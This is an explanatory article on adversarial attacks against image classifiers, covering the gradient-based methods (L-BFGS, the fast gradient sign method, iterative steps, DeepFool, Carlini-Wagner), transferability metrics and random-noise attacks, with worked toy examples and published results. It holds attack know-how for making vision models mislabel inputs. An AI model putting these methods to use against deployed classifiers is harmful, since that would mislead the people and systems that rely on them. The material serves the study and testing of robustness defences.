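# Early pixel and noise attacks on image classifiers, and how they differed from transferable attacks

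## Image classifiers, perturbations and what it means for an attack to transfer

An image classifier is a model that takes a picture and scores each label in a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. Its answer is the label with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model mislabels it. The name dates from the end of 2013, when *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that changes too faint for a person to see could make a deep neural network mislabel a photograph. Over the next four years researchers found many more ways to do this, usually computing each altered image from one particular model. An attack transfers when a different model also mislabels the altered image.

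The meaning of "adversarial example" has changed. Szegedy and colleagues meant inputs with imperceptible changes. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, recalls coining the phrase while helping to write their paper, but now prefers to use it for any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, however large the change.

### From pixel values to a label

A computer stores a greyscale picture as a list of numbers, one per pixel, often on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A 28-by-28-pixel picture of a digit is a list of 784 numbers. A colour picture needs three numbers per pixel. A neural network passes this list through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes how the network produces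 one raw number per label at the end, called a logit, and how a function called softmax turns the logits into positive scores that add up to 1. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 become scores of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Because the scores always add up to 1, even a picture that shows no object gets a label.

Training sets the weights using labelled examples. A loss function measures how far the scores are from the right answer. The training program then computes the gradient with respect to the weights, which describes how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. It does this by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule from the last layer back to the first.

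An attacker can hold the weights fixed and carry the same calculation back to the pixels. This produces the gradient with respect to the image. It contains one number per pixel, which is the rate at which the loss (or some chosen score) changes as that pixel gets brighter.

Take a picture of four pixels, (0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8), and a model with two labels, "cat" and "dog". Suppose that the dog logit minus the cat logit is

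g = x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃ − 2x₄ + 0.4.

For this picture g is −0.5, so the label is "cat". The model is linear, so its gradient is the same for every picture and equals the weights, (1, −1, 2, −2). The decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the top label changes, lies where g is 0. An attacker can cross it by brightening the pixels whose gradient is positive and darkening the others. Changing each pixel by 0.1 in this way gives (0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7), for which g is +0.1 and the label is "dog". In a deep network the gradient varies from picture to picture and reliably predicts the effect of only small changes, so many attacks take small steps and recompute it after each one.

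### Measuring the change

The perturbation is the altered image minus the original, pixel by pixel. This literature often uses three measures of its size. L0 is the number of pixels changed. L2 is the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L-infinity is the largest change to any single value. Here are three perturbations of the four-pixel picture.

| Perturbation | L0 | L2 | L-infinity | g afterwards | Label |
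|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+0.1, −0.1, +0.1, −0.1) | 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 | dog |
| (0, 0, +0.4, 0) | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | +0.3 | dog |
| (+0.1, +0.1, +0.1, +0.1) | 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.5 | cat |

Whether one successful change is smaller than another depends on the measure. An attack that minimises L0 changes a few pixels conspicuously, while one that limits L-infinity spreads a faint change over the whole picture. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values differs.

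Carlini and Wagner treat all three measures as reasonable but imperfect approximations of how different two pictures look to a person. Goodfellow uses handwritten digits to show that a different digit can be closer in L2 distance than a noisy copy of the same one. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel moved a "4" by an L2 distance of 4.8 and left it a 4, while an untouched "4" and "9" from the same dataset were only 2.83 apart. In L-infinity distance, the noisy copy is correctly the closer of the two (0.3, compared with 1.0 for the pair of digits), which is part of Goodfellow's argument for using that measure.

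Papers also measure distortion on different scales. Szegedy and colleagues report a root-mean-square distortion, which is L2 divided by the square root of the number of values, with pixel values from 0 to 1. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) uses the same formula with pixel values from 0 to 255. The first perturbation in the table would be 0.1 in the first paper and 25.5 in the second.

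### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can see

A targeted attack tries to make the classifier give one chosen wrong label, while an untargeted attack is easier because any wrong label will do. Carlini and Wagner point out that an untargeted attack can be built by running a targeted attack for every wrong label and keeping the result closest to the original image.

An attacker with white-box access knows the model's weights and can compute gradients. An attacker with query access can only submit images and read the output, which is either a bare label or the full set of scores. Many papers use "black box" for anything short of white-box access, and Goodfellow complains that they use the term inconsistently. It can cover both an attacker who sends thousands of queries and one who sends none. Transfer matters most to the attacker with no queries, who has to build the image on another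 model and can't test it on the target first.

The source model, also called the "surrogate" or "substitute", is the model whose gradients or scores the attacker uses to make the altered image. The victim model is the one the attacker gives the finished image to. In a plain white-box attack, they are the same model.

The toy example shows how transfer can fail. Suppose a second model computes x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₄ − 1.3, and positive values again mean "dog". The original picture scores −0.4, so both models label it "cat". The faint four-pixel change that fooled the first model raises the second model's score only to −0.1, and the label stays "cat". Changing the third pixel alone raises the score to +0.4, so that attack does transfer, because both models happen to give that pixel a weight of 2. With other weights, the four-pixel change could transfer and the single-pixel change could fail.

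### Counting transfers

The transfer rate is the share of images fooling the source model that also fool the victim model, but the counting method varies between the studies.

Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 images, and the source and victim models both label 900 of the originals correctly. The altered versions of 600 of those 900 fool the source, and 300 of these 600 also fool the victim. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) counts only images that both models first labeled correctly and whose altered versions fooled the source, which gives a transfer rate of 300 out of 600, or 50%. Dividing by all 1,000 images would give 30%, but the paper rejects that method because the result also depends on the accuracy of both models and the strength of the attack.

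Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, report the proportion of images made to fool one model that a second model also misclassifies. When comparing models of the same type, they tuned the attacks until nearly every image fooled the first model, so almost all the images counted were successful attacks on it. But the proportion still includes images that the second model would have misclassified without any alteration. Szegedy and colleagues likewise report the second model's error rate on the altered images.

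Liu and colleagues used only 100 photographs that all five of their models labelled correctly, which excluded ordinary mistakes. For untargeted attacks, they report the victim's accuracy on the altered images, so a low figure means strong transfer. For targeted attacks, they report a "matching rate", the share of images to which the victim gives the attacker's chosen label. They need separate measures because an image altered so that the source model labels it "dog" may be labelled "sofa" by the victim, which counts as successful transfer for an untargeted attack but not for a targeted one.

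### Three things called noise

Random noise changes pixels by chance, without using information from any model. It is called white noise when the changes are independent of one another. Adding it to photographs tests how well a classifier classifies degraded pictures.

Optimised static starts from random pixels rather than a photograph. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) altered some of the pixels at random and kept an altered version whenever a network's score for some label went up. After many rounds, the picture still looked like television static to a person, but the network gave it a label with high confidence. Nguyen and colleagues call such pictures "fooling images". They also describe some of them as white noise, which is accurate about how they look, but choosing the pixels took thousands of queries to a network.

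A computed perturbation is a change to a real photograph that an attacker has worked out from a model. It differs from random noise, although it often looks like coloured speckle when magnified for display and is still called noise. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), for example, defines a perturbation as the noise added to the original sample. In the table above, the first and last perturbations have identical sizes by all three measures, but only the first changes the label. Four pixels can each move up or down by 0.1 in sixteen combinations, and only the one that follows the signs of the gradient turns this "cat" into a "dog". In a picture with thousands of pixels, a random draw has practically no chance of matching such a pattern. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains that the effects of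 zero-mean random noise on a weighted sum cancel out on average, while those of a computed perturbation all push the sum the same way.

### What "tied to one model" can mean

People describe the early attacks as tied to a single model, which can mean three different things. One is that the attacker computed the image from that model, but such an image may still fool other models. Szegedy and colleagues computed each perturbation from one network, and a fair share of the resulting images also fooled others.

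It may also mean that the researchers tested the image only on that model. Much of the early work did this, since many researchers wanted to know how fragile a given network was and had no reason to try a second one. An image that was never tested on other models might transfer to all of them, some of them or none.

It may also mean that the image fails on other models. Only this meaning is a finding about transfer, and establishing it requires an experiment with a second model. Nguyen and colleagues ran such an experiment on patterned fooling images made with a single method. Some of the images scored at least 99.99% on two networks, while others scored high on the network used to make them but not on the second.

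### Datasets and networks

MNIST is a collection of greyscale handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, with 60,000 training images. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, including aeroplanes, cats and ships. ImageNet is a far larger collection of photographs. The version used in its 2012 competition has 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes.

The networks are all convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across the picture to pick up local patterns. AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition by a wide margin and turned computer vision towards deep learning. Network in Network (2013) replaces the usual simple filters with small neural networks. VGG (2014) stacks many layers of small filters, and its VGG-16 version has sixteen layers with weights. GoogLeNet (2014) runs filters of several sizes side by side within each block.

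### Before and after 2013

Attacks on classifiers are older than attacks on deep networks. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a contest between a filter and a sender who rewrites messages to get past it. Filters were mostly linear then, and *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) explains that the standard attack was to change the words with the largest weights first, so that the message stayed readable. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013, posted online in 2017) showed that following the gradient also defeats non-linear models, including small neural networks. Some researchers had hoped that such models would resist attack. Biggio, Corona and colleagues mainly targeted software that detects malicious PDF files, but they also altered a handwritten "3" so that a linear classifier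 read it as a "7", with changes that a person could easily see. In the PDF experiments, an attacker who lacked the real model and trained a stand-in on just 100 files evaded detection only slightly less often than one with full knowledge. Biggio and Roli count this as the first demonstration of transfer, in the easy case where both models use the same learning method on different data.

The main attacks of the following years appear below under the year each paper first came out online. *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) surveys most of them.

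- **2013:** Szegedy and colleagues search for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label.
- **2014:** Goodfellow and colleagues replace the search with a single step along the signs of the gradient, and Nguyen and colleagues evolve their fooling images.
- **2015:** Nicolas Papernot and co-workers alter a small share of the pixels, picked by their influence on the scores. Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and co-workers publish DeepFool, which heads for the nearest decision boundary.
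- **2016:** Alexey Kurakin and co-workers repeat the one-step method in small steps. Carlini and Wagner build a separate attack for each of the three measures of size. Moosavi-Dezfooli's group finds single perturbations that work on most photographs, Papernot and colleagues attack commercial services through substitute models, and Liu and colleagues compute images against several source models at once.
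- **2017:** Pin-Yu Chen and co-workers estimate gradients from queries alone. Jiawei Su and co-workers change a single pixel, and Yinpeng Dong and co-workers add momentum to the repeated-step attack so that its images transfer better.

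## Small changes to every pixel, computed from one model's gradient

Between 2013 and 2016, researchers published five main ways of using a network's gradient to make a faint change to every pixel. In each, the attacker computes the gradient from one network's weights, usually many times per image. The methods differ in what the attacker minimises, and so in how far past that network's decision boundary the finished image lies.

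### The smallest change that produces a chosen label

Szegedy and colleagues treated the attack as a minimisation problem. Given an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest perturbation r, measured by L2 norm, that made the network label x + r as l while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1.

The condition on the label is awkward because labels change abruptly. Most small changes leave the label as it was, which tells an optimiser nothing about where to go next. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition with a penalty and minimised

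c·|r| + loss(x + r, l).

The first term keeps the picture close to the original, the second pushes it towards being classified as l, and the constant c sets their relative weight. The attack minimizes the sum with L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that estimates a function's curvature from recent gradients. Each step requires computing the source model's loss and gradient again.

The four-pixel picture from the introduction shows the effect of c. The model has weights (1, −1, 2, −2) and labels the picture "cat" because g, the dog logit minus the cat logit, is −0.5. Let the loss be minus the logarithm of the softmax score for "dog". With c = 1, the picture that minimizes the objective has g = 0.77, well inside "dog". With c = 1.5, it has g = 0.10, just over the boundary. With c = 1.6, it has g = −0.02, so the label is still "cat" and the attack fails. With c = 2, the minimum is the original picture.

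The smallest successful change therefore comes from the largest c that still works. Szegedy and colleagues describe a line search for the *minimum* c, which doesn't fit their formula as printed. Carlini and Wagner restate it as a search for the c that gives the closest adversarial example. Either way, the attacker must rerun the whole minimisation for each value of c.

This procedure would find the smallest possible change if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped). A deep network's loss is not convex, so the result is only a close approximation. For AlexNet, the average root-mean-square distortion over 64 photographs was 0.0065, less than two brightness levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Every altered photograph the paper shows for AlexNet was labelled "ostrich". The MNIST models needed more distortion, between 0.058 and 0.14. The highest figure came from a linear classifier trained with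 a very heavy penalty on large weights, which also had the highest error on ordinary test digits, at 20%.

Szegedy and colleagues also asked how such small changes could have such large effects. For each of AlexNet's eight layers of weights, they computed an upper limit on how much the layer can magnify a change in its input. The limits run from 2.75 to 11, and their product, about 790,000, is an upper limit for the whole network. A limit this high doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist, though a low one would have ruled them out.

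The method was slow. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, later timed it at more than 50 seconds for a single CIFAR-10 image on a laptop.

### One step along the signs of the gradient

Goodfellow and colleagues arrived at a much cheaper attack by thinking about linear models. A linear model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, giving the score w·x. Adding a perturbation η changes the score to

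w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η.

Suppose that no pixel may change by more than ε. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker adds ε to each pixel with a positive weight and subtracts ε from each pixel with a negative one. In symbols, η = ε·sign(w). Each pixel then contributes ε times the absolute value of its weight. If there are n pixels and the average absolute weight is m, the score rises by

ε·(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn.

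The L-infinity size of the perturbation stays at ε however many values the image has, but the shift in the score grows with the number of values. A colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values. If the average weight were 0.001, changing each value by one brightness level (1/255) would still move the score by about 1.05.

A deep network isn't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the popular designs are close enough, because engineers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train. They approximated the network's loss J around the image by a straight-line function, whose weights are the gradient, and applied the same rule:

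η = ε·sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

Here θ stands for the network's weights, y is the correct label and ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the pixels. This attack, called the fast gradient sign method, takes one pass of backpropagation, so the source model's weights enter the calculation once.

Here is the step on the four-pixel picture. Softmax gives "cat" 62% and "dog" 38%. The loss is minus the logarithm of the cat score, and its gradient works out as the dog score times the weights:

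0.38 × (1, −1, 2, −2) = (0.38, −0.38, 0.76, −0.76).

The signs are (+, −, +, −), so with ε = 0.1 the step is the same faint change that produced a "dog" in the introduction. The average absolute weight m is 1.5 and the number of pixels n is 4, so g rises by εmn = 0.1 × 1.5 × 4 = 0.6, just enough to cross the boundary. The cat score drops to about 48%.

The third pixel matters twice as much as the first, yet both move by 0.1. This is the right choice under an L-infinity limit, which applies to each pixel separately, so every pixel can move the full amount at once. For a linear model with two labels, no other perturbation within the limit does more damage, but for a deep network the step is an approximation.

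The attacker picks ε in advance, so the step won't necessarily end near the decision boundary. In the example, the boundary is at ε = 0.083. A step of 0.08 would have left the label at "cat", and a step of 0.25 would have raised g to +1.

On a linear model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, a step of 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The results for all ten digits, and for CIFAR-10, were nearly as bad:

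| Model | Data | ε | Error rate | Average confidence in the wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several weighted sums. A step of 0.25 is a quarter of the way from black to white, which is a visible change. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that it is acceptable because MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank paper, so people can still read the digits. The CIFAR-10 figure is on a different scale because they rescaled those images to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. For ImageNet, they printed one photograph that GoogLeNet mislabelled after a change to each pixel equal to the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

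The method was also fast enough to make training on adversarial examples practical, whereas L-BFGS had required too much computation. Goodfellow and colleagues generated new examples throughout training, always against the current version of the network. The maxout network's error rate on gradient-sign images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

### Many small steps

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, replaced the single step with a series of small ones. Starting from the original image X₀ = X, they repeated

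Xₙ₊₁ = Clip(Xₙ + α·sign(∇J(Xₙ, y))).

The clipping function keeps each pixel within ε of its original value and between 0 and 255. With α set to 1, each step moves a pixel by one brightness level. The number of steps is the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. For ε = 16, this gives 20 steps, four more than a pixel needs to reach the limit.

Taking several small gradient steps instead of one gains nothing on a linear model, since the gradient's signs never change and the steps end where a single step would have. In a deep network, recomputing the gradient at each step lets the attacker follow the source model's loss more closely. The attacker keeps going after the label changes, because the goal is to make the loss as large as possible within the limit on pixel changes.

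Kurakin and colleagues also ran a targeted version. ImageNet has many near-identical classes, and an attack that only makes a network confuse one breed of sled dog with another isn't very interesting. They therefore targeted the label that the network rated least probable for each image, changing the image in steps that lowered the loss for that label.

The source model was Inception v3, a successor of GoogLeNet. A single gradient-sign step halved its accuracy even at ε = 2, but larger steps added little until ε passed 32, when the noise was starting to ruin the picture. Repeated steps left accuracy lower. In samples of 102 random photographs at ε = 8, accuracy fell from 78% to 30% with the single step, from 74% to 27% with the basic repeated method and from 78% to zero with the least-likely-label method. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) also reports that networks misclassify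 more than 99% of images made with the least-likely-label method.

The finer perturbations were easier to destroy. Kurakin and colleagues printed the altered images, photographed the prints with a phone and gave the photographs to the same network. At ε = 16, this undid 12.5% of the successful single-step attacks, 40% of the basic repeated ones and 72% of the repeated ones aimed at the least likely label. They then kept only images that the network had mislabelled with at least 80% confidence, expecting these to survive better. The single-step images did, with 5% undone, but the figures for the two repeated methods rose to 60% and 87.5%. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the repeated steps reach high confidence through subtle combinations of pixel values that a camera destroys. The experiment used the same network throughout, so it didn't measure transfer between models.

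The repeated method is still used today, mostly under the name projected gradient descent (PGD). *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that PGD starts at a random point near the image rather than at the image itself, but that researchers often treat the two methods as identical.

### Heading for the nearest boundary

The gradient-sign attacks require a limit ε, and a generous limit changes most images more than is needed to fool the classifier. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues wanted to measure how close each image is to the decision boundary, so they again looked for the smallest L2 change, this time allowing any wrong label.

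For a linear model with two labels there is an exact answer. The decision boundary is flat, and the shortest way to it is straight across, in the direction of the weights:

r = −(g / ‖w‖²)·w.

In the four-pixel example, g is −0.5 and ‖w‖², the sum of the squared weights, is 10. The perturbation is 0.05 × (1, −1, 2, −2) = (0.05, −0.05, 0.10, −0.10), with an L2 size of 0.158. A gradient-sign step that just reached the boundary would change every pixel by 0.083, for an L2 size of 0.167. The first perturbation is smaller in L2 but larger in L-infinity, because it changes the pixels with larger weights more.

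A deep network's boundary is curved, so DeepFool applies this formula repeatedly. In each round, the attacker computes the gradient of every label's score and treats the network as linear, with those gradients as weights. The estimated distance to each rival label is the gap between its score and the current label's, divided by the length of the difference between their gradients. The attacker moves to the nearest estimated boundary and repeats the calculation from there until the network changes its label. This usually took fewer than three rounds.

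The formula can put the image exactly on the boundary, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiplied the final perturbation by 1.02 to push the image across. In the example, this brings g to +0.01. The method is greedy and doesn't guarantee the smallest change, but it stopped closer to the boundary than earlier attacks did.

The comparison divides the L2 size of each perturbation by the L2 size of the image. The time per image is in brackets. LeNet is a small, early convolutional network.

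| Source model | DeepFool | Single gradient-sign step | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 (0.11 s) | 1.0 (0.02 s) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1.1 s) | 0.12 (0.18 s) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (0.8 s) | 0.047 (0.08 s) | – |

The comparison is a little unfair to the gradient-sign step, which suits L-infinity. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also used a single ε per network, the smallest that fooled it on 90% of the images, while DeepFool fits the size of the perturbation to each image. The gap narrowed when they measured in L-infinity, using a version of DeepFool adapted to that norm. For LeNet, DeepFool's perturbations measured 0.10 against the gradient-sign step's 0.26 on MNIST, and 0.015 against 0.028 on CIFAR-10.

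The size of the change also affected training. Five extra rounds of training on DeepFool images made Network in Network about 40% more robust, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' measure, and left its test error almost unchanged at 11.2%. The same training on gradient-sign images raised the test error to 21.2%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues blame the oversized perturbations, some of which can actually turn one digit into another. Goodfellow and colleagues had found that training on gradient-sign images improved accuracy on MNIST, but they had built the attack into the loss from the start instead of retraining a finished network.

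### A better loss for the same problem

Carlini and Wagner returned to the targeted problem of 2013 and changed almost every part of the solution. Their L2 attack minimises

‖δ‖² + c·f(x + δ),

where δ is the perturbation. The constant c now multiplies the loss instead of the size, so a larger c makes the attack more forceful. The loss f uses the logits, written Z, and the target label t:

f(x′) = max( largest Z(x′)ᵢ with i ≠ t, minus Z(x′)ₜ, 0 ).

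This is the amount by which the target label trails the leading rival. Once the target draws level, f is zero and only the size term is left, so the attacker has no reason to go further and the image settles at the boundary. (An extra setting, which they kept at zero in these experiments, can push the image deeper into the target class.)

In the four-pixel example, the picture doesn't reach the boundary if c is below 0.1. At c = 0.1, the minimum is on the boundary, at the same point that DeepFool finds, and it stays there for any larger c. In a deep network, a larger c makes the result worse because the first steps move the picture toward the target label regardless of the size of the change. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest c for which the attack succeeds.

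Carlini and Wagner chose the logit loss after trying seven losses. Gradients of losses built on the softmax scores can vary enormously. For one such loss, they measured an average gradient of about a millionth near the original image and about a half at the closest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search is then far too large by the end. With random target labels on MNIST, the cross-entropy loss that earlier papers had recommended produced changes with an average L2 size of 4.35, compared with 3.47 for the logit loss.

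To keep pixels in range, they wrote each one as (tanh(v) + 1)/2, which lies between 0 and 1 for any v, and searched over v. This let them use Adam, a fast general-purpose optimiser that can't enforce such limits itself. When comparing the losses, they ran 20 rounds of search over c with 10,000 steps in each, so a single image could take 200,000 steps. They also rounded every pixel to one of the 256 levels that an image file can store. Most earlier work had ignored rounding, but these perturbations were so small that rounding undid some of them. In those cases, they restored the attack with a further search that changed one pixel at a time.

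For untargeted attacks on Inception v3, the changes had an average L2 size of 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool. On CIFAR-10, the averages were 0.17 and 0.85. The attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, but it never took more than a few minutes per image.

For L-infinity, Carlini and Wagner built a similar attack that penalises every pixel change above a threshold and then lowers the threshold. When any wrong label counted as success on Inception v3, this attack, the single gradient-sign step and the repeated steps all needed a change of only about 0.004, or one brightness level. But when the target was a random label, the single step succeeded on 2% of images, the repeated steps on 99% and the new attack on all of them.

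Carlini and Wagner designed these attacks to test defensive distillation, a defence that had reportedly cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. It trains a network so that its logits are about 100 times larger. The softmax scores are then so close to 0 and 1 that their gradient rounds to zero in ordinary computer arithmetic, which leaves L-BFGS and DeepFool without a usable gradient. Carlini and Wagner's attacks use the logits instead, and fooled the defended networks on every image. The changes were only slightly larger than before, because the defence had hidden the gradient without moving the decision boundary very far.

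### Testing defences today

Researchers now study white-box attacks mainly to test how a system performs in the worst case and whether a proposed defense works, according to the US standards agency NIST (2025).

The usual tool is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them: two versions of PGD that need no manual tuning, a boundary-seeking attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which needs only queries. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for defended models. RobustBench ranks models by robust accuracy, the share of images a model still labels correctly when the attacker may make any change up to a fixed size. For L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, the limit is 8 brightness levels out of 255.

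Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Frontiers* that ranking models at a single limit on the size of the change gives unstable results. When they varied the limit for L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defended models moved by at least five places. They propose finding the smallest change that fools a model on each image, which returns to the 2013 minimisation problem in untargeted form, and plotting accuracy against the size of the change. Their pool of attacks contains later minimum-size methods and an adapted PGD, but none of the five original attacks. *AttackBench* (2024) compared more than 100 attack implementations and found that very few outperformed the rest, and that programming faults kept many from finding better solutions or from running at all.

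The single gradient-sign step is still used as a quick check. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), which has AI agents audit medical models, uses it as the main gradient-based test of robustness and as one component of a broader security score.

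## Random noise added to a photograph

Gradient attacks need the source model's weights, while random noise can be added to a photograph without any model. But to fool a classifier, random noise has to change the pixels far more than a gradient attack does, usually enough for anyone to see.

### Why random changes mostly cancel out

A 32-by-32 colour picture has 3,072 values. If a linear model takes these values as inputs and every weight has the same absolute value m, a gradient-sign step of ε per value raises the score by 3,072εm.

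If a coin toss decides the direction of each change, about half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so the average shift over many draws is zero. The changes in a single draw rarely cancel exactly, and the typical shift (the standard deviation) is εm times the square root of 3,072, or about 55εm. The aligned perturbation has the same L0, L2 and L-infinity size but shifts the score about 55 times as far. This ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, so it grows with resolution and reaches about 518 for a colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels.

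Suppose that each weight is 0.1 in size and the score is 1 short of the decision boundary. The aligned change reaches the boundary by moving each value by 0.0033, less than one brightness level out of 255. Random noise has to move each value by 0.18, or 46 levels, for its typical shift to be that large. Even then, only about one draw in six crosses the boundary, because half of all draws push the score the wrong way. Repeated draws don't help much either, since fewer than one in 50 million achieves even a tenth of the shift from an aligned change of the same size.

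If the weights are unequal, the gradient-sign step loses some of its advantage over random noise of the same L2 size. A perturbation proportional to the weights, like DeepFool's, keeps the full square-root advantage.

### How far noise has to go in a deep network

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended this result to deep networks. It compared the shortest L2 distance from an image to the decision boundary, which DeepFool estimates, with the L2 distance to the boundary along a random direction, going forwards or backwards.

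If the boundary is flat and the image has n pixel values, a random direction is almost at right angles to the shortest route to the boundary. A step in that direction moves the image towards the boundary by only about 1/√n of the step's length, so the random route is about √n times as long as the shortest one.

Fawzi and colleagues also studied a mixture of the two, which they call semi-random noise. The attacker draws k random patterns, then uses the model to search all their combinations for the smallest one that fools it. This change must be about √(n/k) times the shortest distance. If k is a hundredth of n, the factor is only 10, and the change might still be too faint to notice. A classifier that is very sensitive to computed perturbations is therefore also sensitive to noise that is mostly random.

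For a flat boundary, the estimate is accurate with high probability once k reaches about 250. For a single random direction, the results vary more because some directions run almost parallel to the boundary. For a curved boundary, the relation still holds to within constant factors if the curve is gentle enough. Fawzi and colleagues measure the curvature by the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary at its sharpest bend. With k at a hundredth of n, this radius must be at least about 500 times the image's distance from the boundary. The condition applies separately to the boundary between each pair of neighbouring labels, since sharp corners always occur where three labels meet.

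They didn't measure the radius, which is hard to estimate in so many dimensions. They plotted two-dimensional slices through the boundaries of three classifiers, and the boundaries in these slices were close to flat away from the corners. They also tested the formula directly on 1,000 random samples for each of four classifiers. The table gives the average size of the change needed, divided by the size the formula predicts.

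| Classifier | k = n/4 | k = n/16 | k = n/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.10 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.04 |

These averages support the formula for semi-random noise, though individual MNIST images varied considerably, with a standard deviation of 0.34 at k = n/100. For purely random noise, the paper gives only one example, a photograph of a cauliflower. Three different perturbations each made VGG-F classify it as an artichoke. The random noise was plainly visible, as expected when √n is about 400. With ten random patterns to combine, the factor drops to about 125, and the change was much harder to see. The computed perturbation was the smallest of the three.

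The patterns don't have to look like noise. In another demonstration, Fawzi and colleagues combined copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in different sizes and positions to change a photograph's label to "pineapple" without visibly changing the photograph. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, later derived similar results for noise drawn from other distributions, and found that these results accurately predicted how deep networks behaved.

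### Random and computed changes of the same size

Szegedy and colleagues compared the two kinds of change in 2013. They trained three small networks on MNIST and tested them on digits with added Gaussian noise, in which each pixel's change is drawn at random from a bell curve. The sizes in the table are root-mean-square distortions.

| Change to the digits | Error, network 1 | Error, network 2 | Error, network 3 |
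|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Gaussian noise, 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Gaussian noise, 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| Perturbation computed on the same network, about 0.06 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Random noise of the same size as the computed perturbations raised the error rate by at most half a percentage point. Szegedy and colleagues then raised the standard deviation of the noise to 1, which equals the full range from black to white. The digits were hardly readable, but 51% still got the right label.

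Training a network on randomly noisy images did little to protect it from adversarial examples, which suggests that they are not simply unlucky noisy images. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this as a control for their adversarial training. They trained one maxout network on digits with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, and another on digits with each pixel's change drawn evenly from the range between −ε and ε. The networks mislabelled 86.2% and 90.4% of gradient-sign images, with an average confidence above 97% in the wrong labels. A network with no special training mislabelled 89.4%, and one with adversarial training mislabelled 17.9%.

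Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the result to the same cancellation. A noisy copy of a digit is often no harder to classify than the original, and sometimes easier, so training on it changes little. They describe adversarial training as a search through all possible noisy copies for the ones that are hardest for the network to classify.

### Noise that did fool classifiers

Random noise fools an image classifier if the attacker adds enough of it. Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017), in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, tested a commercial service that returns a list of labels for any picture a user submits. They knew nothing about its model, training data or full set of labels.

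The experiments mainly used impulse noise, also known as salt-and-pepper noise, which replaces each colour value with probability p, setting it to 0 or 255 with equal chance. The noise level started at p = 5% and rose by five percentage points at a time until the service returned completely different labels. Over 100 ImageNet photographs, this took 14.25% noise on average and never more than 35%. At 10% noise, the service labelled a teapot "biology" and labelled a gazelle "ecosystem", though it had labelled the original gazelle photograph "mammal" with 92% confidence. In 40 portraits, the service stopped detecting the face at 23.8% noise on average. Gaussian noise gave similar results.

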